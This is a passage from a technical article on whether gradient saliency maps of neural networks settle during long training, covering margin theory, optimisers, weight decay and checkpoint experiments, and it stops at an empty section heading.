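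Training images are different because they determine where the limit network's kinks lie. To see when a kink falls exactly on a training image, we need to know what the limit network looks like.

### A settled map is a sum of training images

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the limit. They belong to the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

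$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i(W) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

In a homogeneous network, this is equivalent to finding the largest margin at a given weight length, since we can always rescale the weights. A KKT point satisfies the constraints and has multipliers $\lambda_i \geq 0$, one for each training example, such that

$$W = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla p_i(W), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \text{ whenever } p_i(W) > 1$$

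The weight vector is thus a sum of margin gradients from only the examples with the lowest margin. For a linear classifier, these examples are the support vectors.

Where Theorem 4.1 holds, alignment leads to the same equation. The negative parameter gradient is $\sum_i |\ell'(p_i)|\,\nabla p_i(W)$, and examples with larger margins contribute less and less to this sum as training goes on. If the weights end up pointing along this sum, they satisfy the KKT conditions in the limit. For ordinary ReLU networks, we can instead use Lyu and Li's result that every limit point is a KKT point, once we know that there is only one limit point. Ji and Telgarsky regard alignment as the stronger property and say it is unclear how to derive alignment from convergence to KKT points.

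Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, wrote out the conditions for two-layer ReLU networks. Without biases, such a network computes

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $w_j$ holds the first-layer weights of unit $j$, and $a_j$ is its output weight. At a KKT point,

$$w_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, a_j\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

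The slope $\sigma'$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. At a kink it may be any number from 0 to 1. Each unit's first-layer weights are therefore a weighted sum of training images.

Frei and colleagues used this equation to study accuracy and robustness, and did not discuss saliency maps. But the input gradient of the network is $\sum_j a_j\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$, and substituting their expression for $w_j$ gives a formula for the settled map. It is a derivation from their published condition, not a result they state:

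$$g(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, k(x, x_i)\, x_i, \qquad k(x, x_i) = \sum_j a_j^2\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

The settled map is a sum of the lowest-margin training images, each with the sign of its label (+1 or −1). Away from kinks, the factor $k(x, x_i)$ is the sum of $a_j^2$ over the units that are on for both $x$ and $x_i$. If no unit is on for both, $x_i$ contributes nothing to the map at $x$.

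At a KKT point, the factor $a_j^2$ is half of unit $j$'s contribution to the squared length of the whole weight vector, because $|a_j| = \|w_j\|$ there. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves this equality for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, whose slope is small rather than zero when they are off. The same calculation works for ordinary ReLU units.

Some properties of settled maps follow from the formula. If a pixel is black (value 0) in every lowest-margin training image, its score is 0 in the map of every image, even an image in which that pixel is bright. The map of an image $x$ depends on $x$ only through the units that $x$ switches on, so two images that switch on the same units have identical maps. A training image can contribute to the map of $x$ without looking much like $x$, as long as the two images switch on at least one of the same units.

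The number of training images a map combines depends on how many have the lowest margin. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) trained two-layer networks of 1,000 units on random points on a sphere with random labels, until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. They counted an example as having the lowest margin if its margin was within 10% of the minimum, and at least 92% of the training set met this criterion in every setting they tried. Their largest sets had about 31,600 examples with 1,000 coordinates each, so a map could combine some 29,000 examples. They note that the data were uniformly distributed, without clusters, and real photographs may behave differently.

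### An example with two pixels

Take images with two pixels, $p$ and $q$. The training set contains (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1. A network with two hidden units can satisfy the KKT conditions as

$$\Phi(p, q) = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$$

Here $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_1 = 1$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_2 = -1$. Both training images have a margin of 1, and both multipliers are 1.

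Now consider the image (0.9, 0.1), in which the first pixel is nine times as bright as the second. The output is 0.8, so the network's answer is +1. Both units are on, and the formula gives

$$g = 1 \cdot (1, 0) - 1 \cdot (0, 1) = (1, -1)$$

If we drop the signs to draw the map, the two pixels are equally bright. But blanking the first pixel changes the output from 0.8 to −0.1 and reverses the decision, while blanking the second only raises the output to 0.9. The map is correct as a derivative, since equal small changes to either pixel change the output by the same magnitude. It has also converged, so further training will not separate the pixels. Gradient times input separates them, with scores of 0.9 and −0.1.

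The second pixel gets its score from the training image (0, 1), because a trace of brightness in that pixel is enough to switch on the second unit. Researchers use the term "feature leakage" for this kind of carry-over from other images.

At the training image (1, 0), the second unit's input is zero, so the image lies on a kink. Suppose training has brought $w_2$ to $(\varepsilon, 1)$, with $\varepsilon$ close to zero. The map is about (1, −1) if $\varepsilon$ is positive, because the second unit is on, and (1, 0) if $\varepsilon$ is negative, because it is off. The cosine similarity between these maps is only 0.71, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If $\varepsilon$ kept changing sign as it shrank, the map would never converge, and the directional convergence theorem does not rule this out.

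In this example, gradient flow doesn't oscillate. As long as $\varepsilon$ is positive, the second unit lowers the score of an image whose label is +1, so training reduces $\varepsilon$ until it reaches zero. The map then depends on the slope that the software assigns to a ReLU unit at zero, which is some constant between 0 and 1 (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021, *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*). A slope of 0 gives the map (1, 0) and a slope of 1 gives (1, −1). If $\varepsilon$ is negative from the start, it stays negative and the map settles at (1, 0) with any software. So even when the map at a kink settles, the limit network alone doesn't determine it. In a larger network, other training images can keep affecting the same unit, so this argument no longer rules out oscillation.

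SmoothGrad avoids the problem because the noise moves almost every copy of the image off the kink. With a little noise, about half the copies switch the second unit on, so the average signed gradient is about (1, −0.5) whichever way $w_2$ approaches its limit.

Squared ReLU units change both results. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)^2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)^2$ is also a KKT point for these two training images, and its input gradient is $(2p, -2q)$ when neither pixel is negative. At (0.9, 0.1) the map is (1.8, −0.2), so the faint pixel's score is a ninth the size of the bright pixel's. At (1, 0) the map converges to (2, 0), because the gradient of a squared ReLU unit rises gradually from zero. The misleading map in the first network therefore comes from the jump in the ReLU's gradient at zero, not from convergence itself.

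### More pixels and more clusters

Vardi and colleagues (2022) analysed the same construction with $d$ pixels. Each of their $d$ training images has a single bright pixel, with value $\sqrt{d}$, and half of the images have each label. They compared two networks that both give every training image a margin of 1. One has biases that keep each unit off unless its own pixel is bright. The other has no biases and smaller weights, so it has a better objective value in the KKT problem. In the second network, every training image lies on the kinks of all the units except its own.

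They studied robustness, but the input gradients of the two networks are easy to work out. In the network with biases, a training image switches on only one unit, and the map highlights the single bright pixel. In the network without biases, a trace of brightness in every pixel switches on all $d$ units and gives every pixel a score of the same size, so for an image with 3,072 values, the one that matters would be indistinguishable from the other 3,071.

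Because of this sensitivity, a small change to an image can reverse the network's decision. Vardi and colleagues showed that a change of length $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.8, is enough for a training image with label +1. When $d = 3{,}072$, the image itself has length 55, and the network with biases keeps its decision under any change shorter than about 28.

Frei and colleagues proved a more general version for data that form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. They showed that, near any given image, two-layer ReLU networks at KKT points are sensitive to changes in the directions of all $k$ clusters, whereas an ideal network would respond only to the direction of that image's own cluster. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length around $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses the decision on almost every new example, although the clusters are about $\sqrt{d}$ apart. This change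 is a signed sum of all the cluster centres and is the same for every example, up to its sign.

The theorem holds for every KKT point and for any number of hidden units, so neither longer training nor a wider network would remove the effect. But it assumes that the data has few clusters relative to the number of pixels, which also means a linear classifier can separate the data almost perfectly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for many more clusters, but do not prove it.

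### The limit can depend on the starting weights

The formula describes the map at any KKT point, and a ReLU network can have several. In their 2021 paper, Vardi and colleagues gave an example with two training inputs, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labeled +1, and a network with two hidden units. At the start, the first unit is on for both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is off for both. They proved that the second unit never changes and the first converges in direction to (0, 1). The settled map at either training input is then (0, 1), so only the second coordinate matters.

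If each unit is instead active for a different one of the two inputs at the start, and both output weights are positive, each unit turns towards its own input. After normalisation, the settled map at (1, 0.25) is (0.97, 0.24), with most of the score on the first coordinate. Both networks classify both inputs correctly, but the cosine similarity between their settled maps is 0.24.

The first of these limits is a poor solution to the margin problem. At a margin of 1, its weights have a squared length of 8, compared with about 3.9 for the second. Vardi and colleagues proved that it isn't even a local optimum, because small changes that bring the idle unit into use would shorten the weight vector. Gradient flow still ends there, and the starting condition that leads to it holds with a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. A KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network without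 shared weights is always a local optimum if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example, but it may not be the global optimum.

The idle unit also illustrates a harmless kink. Its weights stay constant while the others grow, so they shrink to zero in the normalised weight vector. In the limit network, the unit's input is exactly zero for every image, but it contributes nothing to the map whether it is on or off.

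### Deep linear networks have one map for every image

In a deep linear network there are no kinks, and the limit does not depend on the starting weights. Such a network multiplies the image by one matrix after another, with no ReLU units in between:

$$\Phi(x; W) = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 x$$

The product of the matrices is a single row vector, so the network computes the same kind of function as a linear classifier. Its training is more complicated, because gradient flow adjusts the layers separately and the gradient for each layer depends on all the others. Let $P_t$ be the product of the matrices at time $t$. Proposition 4.4 of Ji and Telgarsky states that once the loss is below the threshold $\ell(0)$, the direction of this product converges:

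$$\frac{P_t}{\|P_t\|} \to \bar{u}^{\mathsf{T}}, \qquad \bar{u} = \arg\max_{\|u\| = 1}\, \min_i\, y_i\,(u \cdot x_i)$$

The vector $\bar{u}$ is the unique maximum-margin vector, the direction that makes the smallest margin of any training example as large as possible. The input gradient of the network is the product of the matrices, so the proposition also describes saliency maps, though the paper does not present it that way. The normalised map converges to $\bar{u}$ for every image, including the training images, and for every starting point from which training reaches the threshold.

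Alignment does real work in this proof. Backpropagation gives the gradient for layer $j$ as a column vector, computed from the layers above it, times a row vector, computed from the layers below it and the data. By alignment, each layer ends up parallel to its own negative gradient, so each layer must approach the same simple form:

$$\frac{A_j}{\|A_j\|} \to v_j v_{j-1}^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where every $v_j$ has length 1. Neighbouring layers share a vector, so when we multiply the layers together, the inner vectors cancel and only $v_0$ is left. Alignment also makes $v_0$ parallel to the direction in which the loss pulls the product as a whole, and this is the optimality condition for the maximum-margin vector. Earlier proofs had assumed alignment, or had required the support vectors to span the whole space of images.

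For the two training images (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximum-margin vector is (0.71, −0.71), so every image has the same map, with both pixels equally bright. This map correctly shows the input gradient, because in a linear network a small change to a pixel changes the score by the same amount in every image. But a person can't use the map to learn anything about one decision that doesn't also apply to all the others.

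The proposition requires each layer to be a full matrix. In a diagonal network, each layer multiplies each pixel by a separate weight, and the last layer also adds up the results. Vardi and colleagues considered a two-layer diagonal network with a single training image, (1, 2), with label +1. If both layers start with the weights (1, 0), the second pixel's two weights stay at zero throughout training, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. The map settles at (1, 0), which gives the second pixel a score of zero even though it is twice as bright as the first. The maximum-margin vector is (0.45, 0.89).

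## How fast maps settle, and under which training methods

A map can converge so slowly that no one trains a network long enough for it to settle. Soudry and colleagues showed that for a linear classifier, whose map is its weight vector, the distance between the normalised weight vector and its limit shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset. Halving that distance requires squaring the training time. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, and soon becomes negligible while the map is still changing.

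### A two-pixel example

Take a linear classifier with two weights, the exponential loss and two training examples. Multiplied by their labels, the inputs are (1, 0) and (3, 2), so the margins are $w_1$ and $3w_1 + 2w_2$. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = e^{-w_1} + 3e^{-(3w_1+2w_2)}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2e^{-(3w_1+2w_2)}$$

Only the example (3, 2) pushes the second weight, and its push soon dies away because its margin grows at least three times as fast as the other one. With $s = w_1 + w_2$, the two equations combine into $dw_2/ds = 2/(e^{2s}+5)$. Starting from zero weights, the second weight therefore tends to

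$$\int_0^\infty \frac{2}{e^{2s}+5}\,ds = \frac{\ln 6}{5} \approx 0.358$$

The first weight grows like $\ln t$ without limit. The normalised map therefore converges to (1, 0), but only because a growing number slowly dwarfs a constant one:

| Training time | Loss | Second pixel's score, relative to the first | Angle to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 14% | 8.1° |
| 60 | 0.016 | 9% | 5.0° |
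| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5% | 3.0° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 2.6% | 1.5° |
| 800,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 1.7% | 1.0° |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps, so the time in the last row is eight billion steps. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) puts the original training of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, at about 450,000 steps. After that many steps, the map in the example would still be 1.9 degrees from its limit.

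A saliency map two degrees from its limit would look the same as the limit. Even at 5 degrees, the cosine similarity between them is 0.996. The slow rate matters more when the constant part of the weights is large, which can happen when training starts from large weights.

Slow convergence also makes the end of training hard to recognise. Between times 60 and 120, the map turns by only 0.7 degrees, but it is still 4.3 degrees from its limit. By time 800 million, doubling the training time turns the map by about 0.03 degrees, though it is still a degree from its limit.

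The delay comes from the vanishing gradient. If we divide every step by the current loss, gradient flow follows the same path but gets within one degree of its limit at time 20 instead of 800 million. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that step sizes which compensate for the vanishing gradient improve the rate for linear classifiers with exponential loss from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. Ignoring constants, this is an improvement from 0.072 to 0.014 after a million steps.

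### Networks with skip connections

To cover networks with skip connections, Cai and colleagues replaced exact homogeneity with a weaker condition. In a near-homogeneous network the two sides of Euler's theorem may differ, but the difference must grow more slowly than the output can:

$$\big|\langle \nabla_W f(W;x),\, W\rangle - M f(W;x)\big| \leq p'(\|W\|)$$

Here $M$ replaces the degree of homogeneity, and $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $M$, so its derivative $p'$ has degree at most $M - 1$. Polynomials of the same kind must also bound the output and its gradient. For the small network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x + x)$, which has $M = 2$, the difference is $-w_2x$ when the unit is on. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the absolute value of this difference is at most the length of the weight vector, so the network qualifies.

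The training loss must also fall below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. For the small network with the skip connection and the exponential loss, the threshold is $e^{-\|W\|}$ instead of 1, or about 0.05 when $\|W\| = 3$. Cai and colleagues call this condition strong separability. They showed that a near-homogeneous network can meet it if the network's highest-degree part can classify the training set correctly, but they did not show that training always leads to weights that meet it.

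Under these two conditions gradient flow converges in direction. The weights grow like $(\log t)^{1/M}$, as in a homogeneous network, and the loss falls like

$$\mathcal{L} \sim \frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/M}}$$

The result covers residual networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 without batch normalisation, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it excludes ordinary transformers, the networks behind language models. Cai and colleagues also proved directional convergence for gradient descent with any fixed step size, if the loss first falls far enough for that step size. That version requires the network to be twice differentiable in its weights, which rules out ReLU units.

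Going from weights to maps takes more work here than in a homogeneous network, where the length of the weights has no effect on the normalised map. In $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x + x)$, longer weights make the skip connection matter less. Dividing the output by the square of the weights' length $r$ gives

$$\frac{f(r\widetilde{W};x)}{r^2} = \tilde{w}_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tilde{w}_1x + \frac{x}{r}\Big)$$

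and the skip term $x/r$ disappears as $r$ grows. The map can converge only if the input gradient of the rescaled network also converges to that of the network without the skip term. Cai and colleagues assume the corresponding property for gradients with respect to the weights, in order to show that the limit is a KKT point. For input gradients they assume only bounds, and a bounded gradient can oscillate for ever. Their conditions also apply only at the training inputs, whereas a person may want the map of a new image.

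In a residual network with ReLU units, the input gradient is a polynomial in the weights as long as no unit switches on or off. As the weights grow, the highest-degree terms dominate. The normalised saliency map then converges to the map of the same network without its skip connections, provided those terms don't cancel and the image isn't at a point where the gradient of the network without skip connections jumps.

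No real network would get close to this limit, so it is a poor guide to the maps of the residual networks people use. In ResNet-18 each skip connection bypasses two layers, so its share of a block's output is inversely proportional to the square of the weights' norm. To halve that share, the norm must grow by 41%. Since the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/18}$, $\log t$ must become 512 times as large. A run that had reached $t = 1{,}000$ would have to continue until $t$ had more than 1,500 digits.

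### Random batches

Gradient flow uses the whole training set at every moment. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used in practice, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. A step can lower the margin of an example outside the batch, so the smoothed margin no longer has the steady rise that the proof for gradient flow requires.

Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, analysed this method with a constant step size, including for ReLU networks. They proved that, with probability 1, the distance between the weights' direction and a set of critical directions shrinks to zero. For the usual gradients, this set consists of the directions of KKT points. The normalised margin also converges.

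This result still holds with batch noise, because the noise affects the direction less and less over training. As the weights grow and the loss approaches zero, each step becomes small compared with the length of the weight vector. Schechtman and Schreuder showed that the effective step size for the direction falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of steps, even with a constant learning rate. These effective step sizes still add up to infinity, so the direction never gets stuck.

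Weights that approach a set of critical directions need not settle on one of them. If the directions form a curve, like the rim of the Mexican hat, the weights can drift along it forever. If the directions are isolated, the shrinking steps prevent the weights from jumping between them, so the weights approach a single direction. Some drift would also be harmless. In a two-layer linear network, rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes the weights but not the output or the map. Schechtman and Schreuder do not show which of these cases applies to a real network.

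They also assume that late in training the normalised margin stays above some positive number. Under gradient flow this follows once the loss is low enough, but with random batches and ReLU kinks, a low loss at one step does not guarantee that the margin stays above that number in later steps.

### Adam and Muon

Many networks are trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones, which can change the map that training converges to. For example, if a linear classifier starts from zero and has one training image, (1, 2), with label +1, the normalised map under gradient flow is (0.45, 0.89), so the second pixel is twice as bright as the first. Under Adam, both weights grow at the same speed, and the map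 is (0.71, 0.71).

Gronich and Vardi (2026) showed that this difference extends to deep networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Muon, a newer method, adjusts each weight matrix's update to be equally strong in every direction. They studied smooth networks and learning rates that fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, where $L$ is the degree of homogeneity. Under Adam, the limit is a KKT point for maximising the margin with the largest single weight held fixed. Under Muon, the fixed quantity is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, which is the most that any of them can stretch a vector.

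These results assume that the weights converge in direction, which Gronich and Vardi list as an open problem to prove. As evidence for it, they trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits. With every method they tried, the cosine similarity between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training. This is consistent with convergence, but also with a slow drift that had not finished. In the two-pixel example, the similarity between times 60 and 120 is above 0.9999 even though most of the remaining angle is still to go.

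One of Gronich and Vardi's observations suggests that saliency maps may not settle in ReLU networks. Their proof extends to ReLU units if the rescaled gradients of each training example's output with respect to the weights also converge. This would follow if every hidden unit eventually stayed on or stayed off for each training image. The condition appeared to fail in their experiments on digits. The input gradient also depends on which units are on, so maps of training images could keep jumping even while the weights converge. How far they would jump depends on how much the switching units contribute to the output, which Gronich and Vardi did not measure.

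*Watch Your Step* shows that the learning rate schedule can matter as much as the choice of training method. With a constant learning rate and a degree of homogeneity above 2, Adam's limit can depend on the initial weights, even in a linear network. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, in which the contribution of old gradients decays exponentially. But the loss also falls exponentially, so new gradients shrink as fast as the contribution of old ones decays. The large gradients from early training therefore keep their influence and permanently fix the relative speeds of the weights.

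The proof uses a deep linear network with one unit per layer and two training inputs, such as (2, 1) and $(M, 0)$, both labelled +1. Under gradient flow, the normalised map converges to (0.89, 0.45) for large $M$, from any initial weights for which training reaches the loss threshold. Adam can converge to any map with two positive scores and a higher score for the second pixel, given a large enough $M$ and suitable initial weights. Training the same network on the same data can therefore produce converged maps that rank the two pixels in opposite orders.

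Adam speeds up training. With its usual memory setting of 0.999 per step, *Watch Your Step* predicts that the loss eventually falls by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps, almost regardless of the schedule. Under gradient descent, each tenfold fall takes about ten times as long as the one before. The analysis leaves out the small constant that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid division by zero. Very late in training, this constant outweighs the shrinking gradients, and Adam begins to behave like gradient descent.

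### Why weight decay changes the question

With weight decay, which adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ to the loss, the weights stay bounded, so the raw map can converge without normalisation.

In the two-pixel example, weight decay makes the map settle much sooner. The data moves the second weight early in training, and that weight then shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, while the first levels off where the gradient from the data balances the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the map is within 1 degree of (1, 0) at a time of about 1,400, compared with 800 million without weight decay. It ends about 0.003 degrees away from (1, 0) because the penalty shifts the limit slightly. Soudry and colleagues recount earlier work showing that this shift disappears as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

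For deep networks, gradient flow with weight decay also converges. The weights stay in a bounded region, where the argument that bounds the path's length requires only definability, not homogeneity, so it also covers networks with biases and skip connections. The limit can again depend on the starting weights. Problems with convergence arise when weight decay is combined with random batches.

Without weight decay, batch noise turns the weights less and less because they grow while the gradients vanish. With weight decay the weights stop growing and the loss stays above zero, so there may always be noise left to turn them. Kosson and colleagues worked out the balance for the weight vector of a single unit. They assumed that noise dominates the gradient, so that the weights follow a random walk. Each noisy step is on average perpendicular to the weight vector and makes it slightly longer, just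 as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either leg. Weight decay makes it shorter. Eventually the two effects cancel, and the length stays constant while the direction keeps turning. For stochastic gradient descent with momentum $\alpha$, the average angle per step is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda}{1+\alpha}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, this gives 0.0032 radians, or 0.19 degrees. AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, has a similar formula and turns the weights by the same angle if $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and its first memory setting is 0.9.

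The formula applies to units whose output does not depend on the length of their weight vector, as is usual with batch normalisation. Kosson and colleagues compared it with measurements on ResNet-50 and on a modified version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights, both trained at a constant learning rate. In layers that met this condition, the rotation settled at the predicted value. The last layer of ResNet-50, which did not meet the condition, rotated more slowly.

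Weights that rotate by the same average angle per step can drift far away or only jitter around a fixed direction. If they followed a random walk, each step of AdamW would keep a share $1 - \eta\lambda$ of the old weights and replace the rest with noise. With the settings above, the expected cosine similarity to an earlier checkpoint would drop to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01 after 50,000, and no saliency map could stay stable. But in a real network the gradient also contains a signal from the data, which can pull the weights back, so they may stay close to a fixed direction.

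The learning rate schedule also affects the rotation. The angle is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so a rate 100 times lower eventually makes the weights turn a tenth as fast. Many schedules lower the rate to almost zero by the end of training. The map then stops changing because the steps are tiny, and it might start changing again if someone raised the learning rate.

### When the loss settles and the weights do not

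A second gap between theory and practice is that the theorems about direction apply only after the network classifies every training example correctly, and networks trained on large datasets may never reach that point.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on ImageNet and recorded its full parameter gradient. Within each period of constant learning rate, the training loss levelled off but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same. The gradient did not vanish at any of the learning rates they tried (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), or in a run extended to 300 epochs, which made no clear progress after about 50. Smaller learning rates led to larger gradients. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the gradient could reach zero.

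If the gradient isn't zero, the next training step will move the weights, but the loss can still level off on average. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with gradient descent on the function $100 \sin\theta_1 \sin\theta_2$. With a step size of 0.01, the two parameters settle at a minimum. With 0.04, they keep moving among a few points, so the loss changes at each step, but its average over time converges. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks, in which changes in the time-averaged loss shrink toward zero. They did not measure saliency maps, and their result allows the map to change at every step, by a little or a lot.

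A saliency map's average over time might converge even when the map itself does not. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some quantities computed from the learned function can have a stable long-run distribution even if the weights keep moving. A saliency map could be such a quantity, since it is computed from the learned function, and averaging it over many late checkpoints would then give a stable map. If the maps are not normalised, their average is the input gradient of the checkpoints' averaged output, so it explains that combined network rather than the single checkpoint someone deploys. Two runs from different starting points may also have different averages.

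### Changes long after the data is fitted

A network can change what it relies on long after it has learned to classify every training example correctly. In grokking, the best-known case, accuracy on new examples stays poor for a long time after the network has fitted the training data, then improves sharply.

The two-pixel example shows how this can happen when the weights start at (5, 50) instead of zero, with the same weight decay of 0.001. The training margins are initially 5 and 115, so both examples are classified correctly from the start, and the training loss is only 0.007. But the map is wrong, because the second pixel is ten times as bright as the first, whereas in the limit it is almost black. The model also outputs −20 for the new input (1, −0.5), which the maximum-margin classifier labels +1.

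Only weight decay pushes the second weight down, and it acts slowly. The first weight stays near 5 while the second shrinks like $50e^{-t/1000}$. The network's answer for the new input becomes correct at about $t = 1{,}560$, and the first pixel becomes the brighter one at about $t = 2{,}250$. Over the whole run, the training loss without the penalty falls only from 0.007 to 0.005, so someone watching it would see no reason to redraw the map.

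Without weight decay, the second weight would stay at 50 while the first grew as $\ln t$, so the first pixel would not overtake the second until a time of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The map does converge to (1, 0), but any practical training run would end while the map still highlighted the wrong pixel.

Small initial weights can also make a map look settled before it is. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* shows that, when the degree of homogeneity is above 2, the weights can stay small for a while and approximately converge in direction before they start to grow. These directions are KKT points of a different problem from the margin problem that governs the end of training. A map drawn during this phase could therefore stay the same across several checkpoints and change later.

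## Experiments that follow one network through training

The theorems describe the end of an infinitely long training run, but people usually stop after a few hundred epochs or fewer. Researchers can see how a saliency map changes in that time by saving checkpoints and computing the map for the same image at each one. Few published studies do this, and most of those follow short runs.

### Margins on CIFAR

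In the experiment closest to the theory, Ji and Telgarsky trained two image classifiers on CIFAR and recorded every example's margin, rather than its saliency map, during training. One was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, modified to be homogeneous. The other was a standard DenseNet, which their theorem doesn't cover because it has biases and skip connections. They trained both on random batches because the dataset was large, and the theorem doesn't cover that either. The margins still levelled off in both networks, and Ji and Telgarsky left the explanation as an open problem.

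They plotted the margins against a measure of how far the loss had fallen, instead of against time:

$$\ln\frac{n}{\mathcal{L}(W_t)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, so $\mathcal{L}/n$ is the average loss. The measure is 2.3 when the average loss is 0.1, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and 9.2 when it is 0.0001. Ji and Telgarsky chose it to remove the effect of the learning rate and other implementation details. For example, a run with ten times the learning rate may reach the same loss in about a tenth of the steps. The two runs would then look different when plotted against time, but much the same when plotted against this measure.

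This axis also makes slow changes visible. Under gradient flow the loss falls roughly like $1/t$, so the axis is close to a logarithm of time. In the linear classifier with two pixels, the angle between the map and its limit is about 0.36 radians divided by $\ln t$, so it roughly halves when the position on the axis doubles. On an ordinary time axis running to 800 million, the drop in this angle from 8.1 to 1.5 degrees would take up about the first eighth of a percent of the plot, and the rest would look flat. A curve that flattens against the logarithm of inverse loss is therefore better evidence of convergence than one that flattens against epochs.

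But a margin does little to constrain a saliency map. The output of a ReLU network without biases is the inner product of the input gradient and the image, so a settled output fixes only the gradient's component along the image. For a CIFAR image, the gradient can still change in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it.

### Word scores over five epochs

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked saliency maps in two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, during fine-tuning. Both models come already trained on large amounts of text, and fine-tuning trains them further on a specific task. The tasks were deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and deciding whether a sentence answers a given question. Each run lasted five epochs, with three seeds per setting.

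After every epoch, Dhayalkar computed gradient times input for the same 500 validation examples. This gives a score to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Dhayalkar dropped the signs, scaled the scores of each example to add up to 1, and compared them with the scores from the epoch before. The result is the explanation drift:

$$D_t = 1 - \frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x),\, \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

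where $\tilde{E}_t(x)$ is the list of scores for example $x$ after epoch $t$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the tokens keep exactly the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch $t$ at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is at or below the run's median drift. It came at epoch 3 in every run. Validation accuracy at that epoch was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak, and Dhayalkar concluded that token scores often stabilise before accuracy peaks.

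However, the rule gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which the drift falls at every epoch. Such a run has four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$, and their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$. Epoch 2 fails the test because the average of $D_2$ and $D_3$ is above the median, and epoch 3 passes because the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$ equals it. Drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would therefore pass at epoch 3, although a drift of 0.6 means that the order of the tokens still changes a great deal from one epoch to the next.

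The comparison with accuracy has a similar weakness. The best accuracy in five epochs can't be lower than the accuracy at epoch 3, so a small gap between them doesn't show that the peak came later. Dhayalkar's remaining evidence is that the drift dropped early in fine-tuning and then stayed low. This is some evidence that token scores can stabilise within a short run, but five epochs are too few to show whether they stay stable.

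In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a made-up token that revealed the label to the start of 80% of the training examples, but to none of the validation examples. The stabilisation point again came at epoch 3, where validation accuracy was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than without the planted token. In 200 training examples that contained the planted token, its share of the total score peaked near the stabilisation point.

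The paper suggests that stopping near the stabilisation point can preserve or improve a model's performance on unusual data. Neither experiment tests this, and the result with the planted token is a reason to doubt it.

### A map that moves to the small primes

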